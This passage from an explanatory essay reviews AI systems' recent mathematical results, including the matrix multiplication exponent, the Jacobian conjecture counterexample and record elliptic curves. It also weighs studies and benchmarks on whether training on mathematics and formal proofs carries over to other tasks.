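| AlphaTensor, 2022 | 4 × 4 matrices with 47, where 1 + 1 = 0 | 2.78, in that arithmetic only |
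| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 4 × 4 matrices with 48 | 2.79 |
| Mathematicians' best upper limit by 2024 | A theoretical bound for very large matrices | 2.371 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A proof covering all methods and sizes | Exactly 2.25 |

The table is a little unfair to AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, which were looking for good methods for small matrices, but it shows how little their discoveries had to do with the exponent. Both systems looked for a specific list of multiplications, which a computer can test by multiplying everything out.

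OpenAI's October proof contained no such list. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) describes the proof as non-constructive, meaning it showed that fast methods exist without producing one. Pass built on one of the proof's ideas to construct an explicit method. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) also provides one.

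The November result is even further from what AlphaTensor could have found. It covers every possible method for matrices of every size, so no number of failed attempts to find a better method could have proved it. The SAT solver that settled the Pythagorean triples problem could check every case because there were finitely many, but this result covers infinitely many.

OpenAI's proof instead assumes that a better method exists and derives a contradiction. Maier explains that such a method would let you repeatedly shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different. Repeated shrinking would eventually take the network below the minimum size set by a separate theorem.

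This argument connects two seemingly unrelated topics. The models may still have tried a vast number of other arguments first, since a finished proof does not show how many failures came before it. But no one had set the problem up for them as a game with a fixed list of moves, as DeepMind's researchers had for AlphaTensor.

### A counterexample that brute force would probably miss

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian of a map is a quantity calculated at each point. If it is not zero at a point, you can reverse the map near that point. The conjecture was that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, you can reverse the map everywhere.

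On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed.

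Checking the counterexample takes minutes, but Tao argues in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The map consists of three polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables. Each polynomial has 120 coefficients, for a total of 360. The Jacobian determinant is constant only if the coefficients of its roughly 1,300 non-constant terms are all zero. Trying every whole number from −10 to 10 for each of the map's 360 coefficients would mean testing about 10⁴⁷⁶ maps.

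Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation that makes the example seem much less mysterious. It starts with the map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Any of the three factors of (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) could have been the linear polynomial, so three different inputs give the same output. With one added condition on the inputs, the map can be reversed locally but not globally. The last step restricts the map to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verified that this works but has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

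Tao's count rules out choosing the coefficients at random, but it doesn't rule out a search limited to maps with some special structure, which could be much smaller. If Claude Fable searched that way, much of the achievement would be choosing the structure. The geometric explanation shows that a suitable structure exists, but people worked it out afterwards, so it isn't evidence that Claude Fable used that structure to find the map.

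### Searching for record elliptic curves

Before 2026, record-breaking elliptic curves came from a more conventional kind of search. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and number theorists study the points on it whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. Drawing a line through two of these points can give another. The rank of a curve is roughly the number of independent points needed to generate all the others. Curves with high rank are very hard to find, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit.

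In 2006, Noam Elkies developed the approach behind the highest of those records, and *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell-Weil rank 17, I* (Elkies 2026) gives the details. He constructed a formula for a family of curves, one for each value of a variable t, with 17 independent points built in. He then searched for values of t that gave curves with more. At t = −9529/5471 he found a curve of rank at least 28, which held the record until someone found one of rank at least 29 in 2024.

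In August 2026 Levent Alpöge and the cryptographer Ava Howell used an internal version of Claude to find elliptic curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that this took them only a few days and a relatively simple prompt, although both already knew a lot about elliptic curves. In October Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found a curve of rank at least 32. The record page *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists 32 independent points on the curve.

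Elkies checked that Alpöge and Howell's curves do not belong to his own family of curves. In late August, Alpöge and Howell had not yet revealed their method.

In Elkies's 2006 search, as in Deep Blue's, a human expert's idea narrowed down where to look, and computers then tested the candidates. Running such a search takes little reasoning, but setting it up takes much more, and people had to do that part in both 1997 and 2006. The relatively simple prompt suggests that Claude did much of the work for Alpöge and Howell. Without knowing their method, it is hard to say whether that work was setting up a search, running one or something else.

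A related result from August 2026 involved more than testing candidates. Elkies had described his 2006 family without publishing its equation, whose coefficients run to about 800 digits. He expected reconstructing it to be a difficult exercise, but was surprised that nobody is known to have done it for almost 20 years. Michael Rubinstein then did so with help from Claude and xAI's Grok. He emailed Elkies a day before Alpöge and Howell's first record appeared.

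## Whether skill at proof carries over to other tasks

Sébastien Bubeck thinks a system that reasons brilliantly about elliptic curves would probably be useful for other things too. A model that writes long proofs has to catch its own errors, and he expects that ability to help it on any task.

Researchers can test for transfer by training a model on mathematics and checking whether it improves at other tasks. They can also compare many models to see whether those that do well at mathematics tend to do well at other tasks. The two methods may give different answers, because if bigger models are better at everything, skill at mathematics will correlate with other skills even if training on mathematics improves only mathematics.

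### Five kinds of mathematical training

*Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared models that had extra mathematical training with counterparts that didn't. The general tests included logic puzzles, science exams, common sense and programming.

| Mathematical training | Model after training | General tests where it improved | General tests where it got worse |
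|---|---|---|---|
| More reading of mathematical text | DeepSeekMath | 6 of 8 | 2 |
| More reading of mathematical text | Rho-Math | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Questions and answers from mathematics, science and engineering | MAmmoTH2 | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Imitating short solutions | Two versions of Mistral-7B | 2 of 8 each | 6 each |
| Imitating long solutions that check themselves | LIMO | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | Qwen2.5-32B-SimpleRL | 3 of 4 | 0 |

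Training on short solutions raised one version of Mistral-7B from 40.7% to 72.4% on school word problems. But both versions then did worse on most of the general tests than a copy trained only on ordinary conversation.

The most surprising case is LIMO, a version of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, trained on just 817 mathematics problems with long solutions. The training raised its score on logic-grid puzzles from 26.4% to 44.5%, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 50.0% to 55.1%. So few problems can hardly have taught it much mathematics, but its answers became longer. On logic questions from a reading test, they grew from about 400 tokens to 2,300 and began to include checks and second attempts.

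A further comparison suggests that this way of working is what carried over. Another model, s1.1, learned from about 1,000 long solutions, mostly to mathematics problems, and improved on five of the six general tests. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten those solutions and trained a new copy on the shortened versions. That copy did worse than the original model on five of the six tests.

This fits Bubeck's argument well, since much of what was cut from the shortened solutions was error checking. It also fits a less exciting explanation, that the model could already solve the puzzles and the training only got it to use more test-time compute on them.

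Longer answers can't explain every gain. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B's score on the same logic questions rose from 54.8% to 63.9%, while the length of its answers barely changed. But it started as a base model, trained to continue text rather than follow instructions, and the reinforcement learning penalised final answers that weren't in the required format. Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish with an answer that a computer can mark.

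### Imitating solutions and finding them

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a more tightly controlled experiment. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's correct solutions, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

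| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
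| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented information | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two copies gained similar amounts in mathematics. On tasks outside mathematics, reinforcement learning improved all eight scores, while imitation improved two and lowered six. More than 20 existing models showed a similar pattern.

Huan and colleagues looked for the reason in the models' choice of words. They asked both copies to write a job resignation email and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. There were 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation, including "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long calculation. A model that learns from its own attempts only has to adjust what it already does, while imitating another model's solutions changes much more, including behavior unrelated to mathematics.

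LIMO also learned by imitation, but it improved on every general test it was given. It imitated 817 examples instead of tens of thousands. Most of the decline in Huan and colleagues' experiment was on tasks that need little reasoning, and LIMO was not tested on such tasks.

The gains from reinforcement learning are less impressive than they look in the table. Both methods raised the planning score from 10.7 to over 65, but mathematics problems probably did not teach that much planning. More likely, the base model often failed to give an answer in a usable form.

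The paper's summary measure has a similar weakness. It is calculated by taking the percentage gain on each test, averaging the gains within each group, and dividing the average for the other tasks by the average for mathematics. For the four tasks that need little reasoning, the score for reinforcement learning is 29%. But a rise from 10.0 to 28.2 on the conversation test counts as a 182% gain, which makes up 88% of the group's total. The gain on following instructions was less than one point.

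The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model mathematics without loss of its other abilities. It is weaker evidence that this training improves them, although the gains of 15 points in science and 11 in programming are hard to dismiss.

### Before and after training on Lean

Both studies mostly used problems with a final answer, such as a number, and neither tested training on formal proofs. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about formal proofs. It covers 321 university-level problems from 13 fields of mathematics, 298 of them stated in Lean. Many also have a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea would help, and a version that asks for an answer in ordinary language.

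The models tested include DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, an open prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, at three stages of its training. The first version of Goedel-Prover started from the same base model.

| Model | Lean proofs | Answers in ordinary language | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 1% | 26% | 53% |
| After imitating Lean proofs | 9% | 32% | 33% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 11% | 37% | 34% |
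| Goedel-Prover, first version | 11% | 5% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model | 11% | 64% | 83% |

As DeepSeek's model learned to write Lean proofs, it got better at working out answers and much worse at choosing the relevant theorem. Goedel-Prover got worse at both. It scored 21% on multiple choice, about what guessing would score with five options.

These provers may still contain the knowledge but no longer tend to answer questions. For a user, the result is the same as if the knowledge were gone. GPT-5.4 wrote about as many correct Lean proofs as either prover and was far better at the other tasks.

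Skill could also transfer in the other direction, from physics to mathematics. In *PhysProver*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a later DeepSeek prover, which had already learned mathematics, on about 5,500 physics statements written in Lean. With 16 attempts at each of 250 new physics statements, it proved 36.4%, up from 34.0% before the training. On miniF2F, the test of mostly competition mathematics, it solved 170 of 244 problems, up from 167.

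The researchers call this "nontrivial generalization", but a difference of three problems could easily be chance. The model gained two problems in algebra and two in number theory, and lost one from a harder contest. Even a larger gain would have shown only that one kind of Lean proof helps with another. The training method also mattered, since the same prover's physics score fell to 27.6% when it was trained to imitate proofs from the physics data instead.

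### Known theorems with unfamiliar definitions

A prover might have learned how to prove things, or mainly how to use Mathlib. The Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I* offers a good way to find out, because it builds much of the subject from scratch, with its own definitions of things like the natural numbers and convergence. In *TaoBench*, Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote 150 of the book's exercises with Mathlib's definitions. The prompts included every definition an exercise needed.

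| Model | Attempts per problem | Mathlib's definitions | Tao's definitions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, larger version | 128 | 73% | 49% | 23 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, smaller version | 128 | 71% | 37% | 33 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 128 | 69% | 41% | 28 |
| Kimina-Prover | 128 | 50% | 22% | 28 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 61% | 46% | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70% | 47% | 23 |

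The first four are specialised provers and the last three are general-purpose models. The provers' scores depended heavily on how many new definitions an exercise contained. When there were none, the provers solved about two thirds of the exercises in either version. When there were ten or more, they solved 53% of the Mathlib versions and only 6% of Tao's.

One of the exercises is to prove backwards induction, which says that if a claim is true of the number n, and is true of m whenever it is true of m + 1, then it is true of every number up to n. The larger Goedel-Prover proved this in 64 of 128 attempts with Mathlib's definitions and in none with Tao's. In Tao's version, "m ≤ n" means that some number added to m gives n, and the model has to prove basic facts about this ordering that Mathlib already supplies.

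Taylor and colleagues attribute the drop to unfamiliar definitions rather than harder mathematics. But a proof that has to establish basic facts first is longer, and a human student would find it harder too. The general-purpose models had to do the same extra work, but they lost only 17 points on average, compared with 28 for the provers. GPT-5.1 also beat the best prover on Tao's versions with a sixteenth as many attempts. So part of the drop probably reflects real difficulty, and the rest reflects the provers' dependence on Mathlib.

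Zhang and colleagues' physics tests show a similar pattern. Specialised provers lagged furthest behind general-purpose models in quantum field theory, where the prompts were about a third longer than elsewhere. No specialised prover reached 30% there, while GPT-5 scored 35% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 39%.

### General-purpose models with Lean tools

General-purpose models often produce the right idea but incorrect Lean code. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) gave one such model, Claude Sonnet 4, tools for searching Mathlib, inspecting the remaining goals and reading Lean's error messages. They compared this system with the same model on its own and with two specialised provers.

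| Problems | Ax-Prover | Claude Sonnet 4 alone | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Kimina-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 51% | 5% | 28% | 31% |
| Abstract algebra | 64% | 8% | 24% | 13% |
| Quantum theory | 96% | 40% | 61% | 57% |

The quantum problems use terms that Mathlib lacks, such as "observable", so each file defines them. In one case, DeepSeek's prover misread the definition of an observable. Claude without tools understood more but failed on a Lean command, and with tools it completed the proof.

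The comparison gives Ax-Prover, made by Axiomatic AI, an advantage because it could make up to 200 calls to the model for each problem, while the others had to write the whole proof in one go. It also cost about $4,000 per thousand problems, compared with $300 for DeepSeek's prover, which could therefore have made 13 attempts for the same money. On problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students, Ax-Prover solved 14% with a newer Claude model. Hilbert, which combines a general-purpose model with a specialised prover, solved 72% with far more computation.

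Srinivasan and Patawar (2026), in *LAMP*, tested AI systems on the combinatorics of words, a subject absent from Mathlib. This field studies patterns in sequences of letters, such as a word that begins and ends with the same shorter word. They wrote a small Lean library for it and a test of 90 theorems, and gave every system the same background material. Three specialised provers solved between 1% and 9% of the theorems, the general-purpose model Kimi K2.6 solved 59%, and the same model with tools and separate agents for planning and writing solved 97%. One of the three theorems it missed was false, and the planning agent identified it as false and so did not produce a proof.

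The 1% score belongs to the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 and looks too low to be reliable. To check that the prover was working, the researchers gave it ten problems from miniF2F. It solved two, whereas its developers had reported 88% with 32 attempts per problem. More attempts would explain some of that gap, but the smaller version solved six of ten in the same check, which suggests that something in the set-up lowered the larger one's score. The other two provers also scored below 10%, however, so the overall contrast with Kimi is probably real.

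### How the proofs go wrong

Yuan and colleagues read through failed attempts on their own problems. Many started from a sensible idea and then went wrong in one of these ways:

- The proof left out a case, or proved something weaker than the theorem.
- It used a tactic that could not do the job, such as one for linear arithmetic on a question about divisibility.
- It cited a plausible-sounding Mathlib theorem that doesn't exist.
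- It repeated the same step over and over without changing the goal.

Lean's error messages helped the models repair local mistakes in the code but rarely helped them fix a bad plan. Codex, running GPT-5.4 with access to tools, proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 alone had missed. Most of its proofs were short, and only seven used a chain of three or more intermediate results. Much of its advantage came from finding the right theorem in the library or a simpler way to write the argument. Results varied a lot between fields. The best specialised prover was strongest in number theory and linear algebra, which are common in its training material. Every system scored zero in topology.

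When the researchers told four models which theorem or idea would be useful, the two general-purpose models proved more theorems, while two versions of Goedel-Prover proved substantially fewer. If a student did worse after such a hint, a teacher would doubt how much the student had understood. But Goedel-Prover was trained mainly on Lean code, so it may have done worse just because English is an unfamiliar kind of input.

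Yuan and colleagues also reworded 30 problems. One original problem is to prove that all the weighted averages of three points fill a certain triangle, and the reworded version refers instead to the smallest convex set containing those points. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in the original wording and none only in the reworded version. If wording made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would happen about 3% of the time. The most common result among the other models was four against two, which could easily happen by chance. Some reworded problems may also be slightly harder, since a prover must first connect convex sets with weighted averages.

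Specialised provers rate low here on Chollet's measure, which rewards handling what training did not cover. Their skill carries over poorly even to other mathematics. Most of the provers tested are small open models from 2025 or earlier, so the results are much weaker evidence about the largest systems.

### Do models that are good at mathematics do well elsewhere?

Among general-purpose models, skill at proof does broadly carry over to other tasks. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto analysed the scores of dozens of open language models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A single factor accounted for about 80% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

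The pattern depends on which models are compared. Yuan and colleagues published scores on all three kinds of task for ten systems, some general-purpose and some specialised. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlation between answering in ordinary language and multiple choice is 0.84 across the ten systems, but the correlation between answering in ordinary language and writing Lean proofs is almost exactly zero. The sample is small, and several of the systems are versions of one another. The contrast is still plausible, because a general-purpose model's score reflects its overall capability, while a prover's also reflects how much other ability its developers gave up for Lean.

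The leading models now do well in fields far from mathematics. GPT-6 Astra, which translated the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean, also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI's previous best model for such work scored 78.5%.

Protein design is a stronger test, because it has been a job for specialised models and experiments show whether a design works. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. For one target involved in the immune system, the model proposed how a small protein might attach to it, then wrote programs to explore shapes that would allow this.

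A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and chose which designs to test. In the laboratory, 35 of 322 designs (10.9%) bound to their targets, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a 19% success rate.

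In a second experiment, GPT-6 models rewrote the target-binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) bound their targets. On a computer-scored test of designing proteins around a required feature, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI's newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

Anthropic had announced similar work in August. Claude designed proteins for 15 targets and succeeded with 14, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Between 22% and 35% of the designs bound, depending on the set-up, compared with 10% to 15% for typical work in the field. Anthropic's full results cover 1,320 designs. Claude also used specialised models, and it compared those that predict protein structure as ways to filter out poor designs.

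These results go far beyond what any specialised prover could do and are good evidence of breadth, but they are not evidence that skill at mathematics carried over to other tasks. The models were presumably trained on a great deal of biology, and nobody has shown how well they would design proteins without their mathematical training.

Chess also shows that a model can be good at one task and bad at another. In informal tests in 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 OpenAI model that simply continued text, played respectable chess when its prompt looked like the record of a match. Newer models that were much better at mathematics, such as o1-mini, played terribly. The form of the prompt made a large difference, and all of these models are now obsolete, so the tests don't show how well current models play.

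### The experiment that would show transfer

Children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling. Computing power and training data could similarly explain why language models that are better at proofs are also better at other tasks. A company that doubles both will probably get a model that is better at proofs and at biology, without either skill having helped the other. Companies also tend to improve their training material in many fields at once.

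People who are good at chess tend to score somewhat above average on tests of mental ability, and many schools have taught chess hoping it would help pupils in other subjects. England's Education Endowment Foundation funded a trial in 100 primary schools, half of them chosen at random to give pupils about 30 hours of chess lessons. A year later, those pupils were no better at mathematics than pupils in the other schools. Some smaller studies had found benefits, but many did not compare chess with another new activity, so the benefits may have come from novelty.

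Skill at chess can be a useful sign of a person's other abilities, as Chollet argued. Similarly, a difficult proof by a general-purpose model is some evidence that it will do well at other tasks, even if training on proofs did not help with those tasks. This inference depends only on a correlation between skill at proof and other skills among general-purpose models. Bubeck's argument that mathematics is a route to general intelligence requires that training on mathematics cause models to improve at other tasks.

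An experiment to test this could work as follows:

1. Start with identical copies of one model that already follows instructions, so that learning to answer in the right format cannot pass for transfer.
2. Train some copies on proofs. Train others for just as long on something else that a computer can mark, such as programming exercises, and leave the rest alone.
3. Test every copy on tasks far from both kinds of training, with the same limit on the length of answers.
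4. Repeat the whole procedure with different random choices and with models of different sizes.

If the copies trained on proofs did best, the proof training would probably be the reason. If the copies trained on programming improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice with reliable feedback, not from mathematics in particular. Huan and colleagues came closest to running this comparison, but they started from a base model and had no copy that practised anything other than mathematics.

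A stricter version of the experiment would also remove mathematics from the model's initial training text, since a model already trained on thousands of textbooks may have gained most of the benefit before the experiment begins. This would require training a large model from scratch twice, which few organisations can afford. Small models are cheaper, but their results may be misleading. DeepSeekMath and Rho-Math are about the same size and both had extra training on mathematical text, yet one improved on six of eight general tests and the other on only four.
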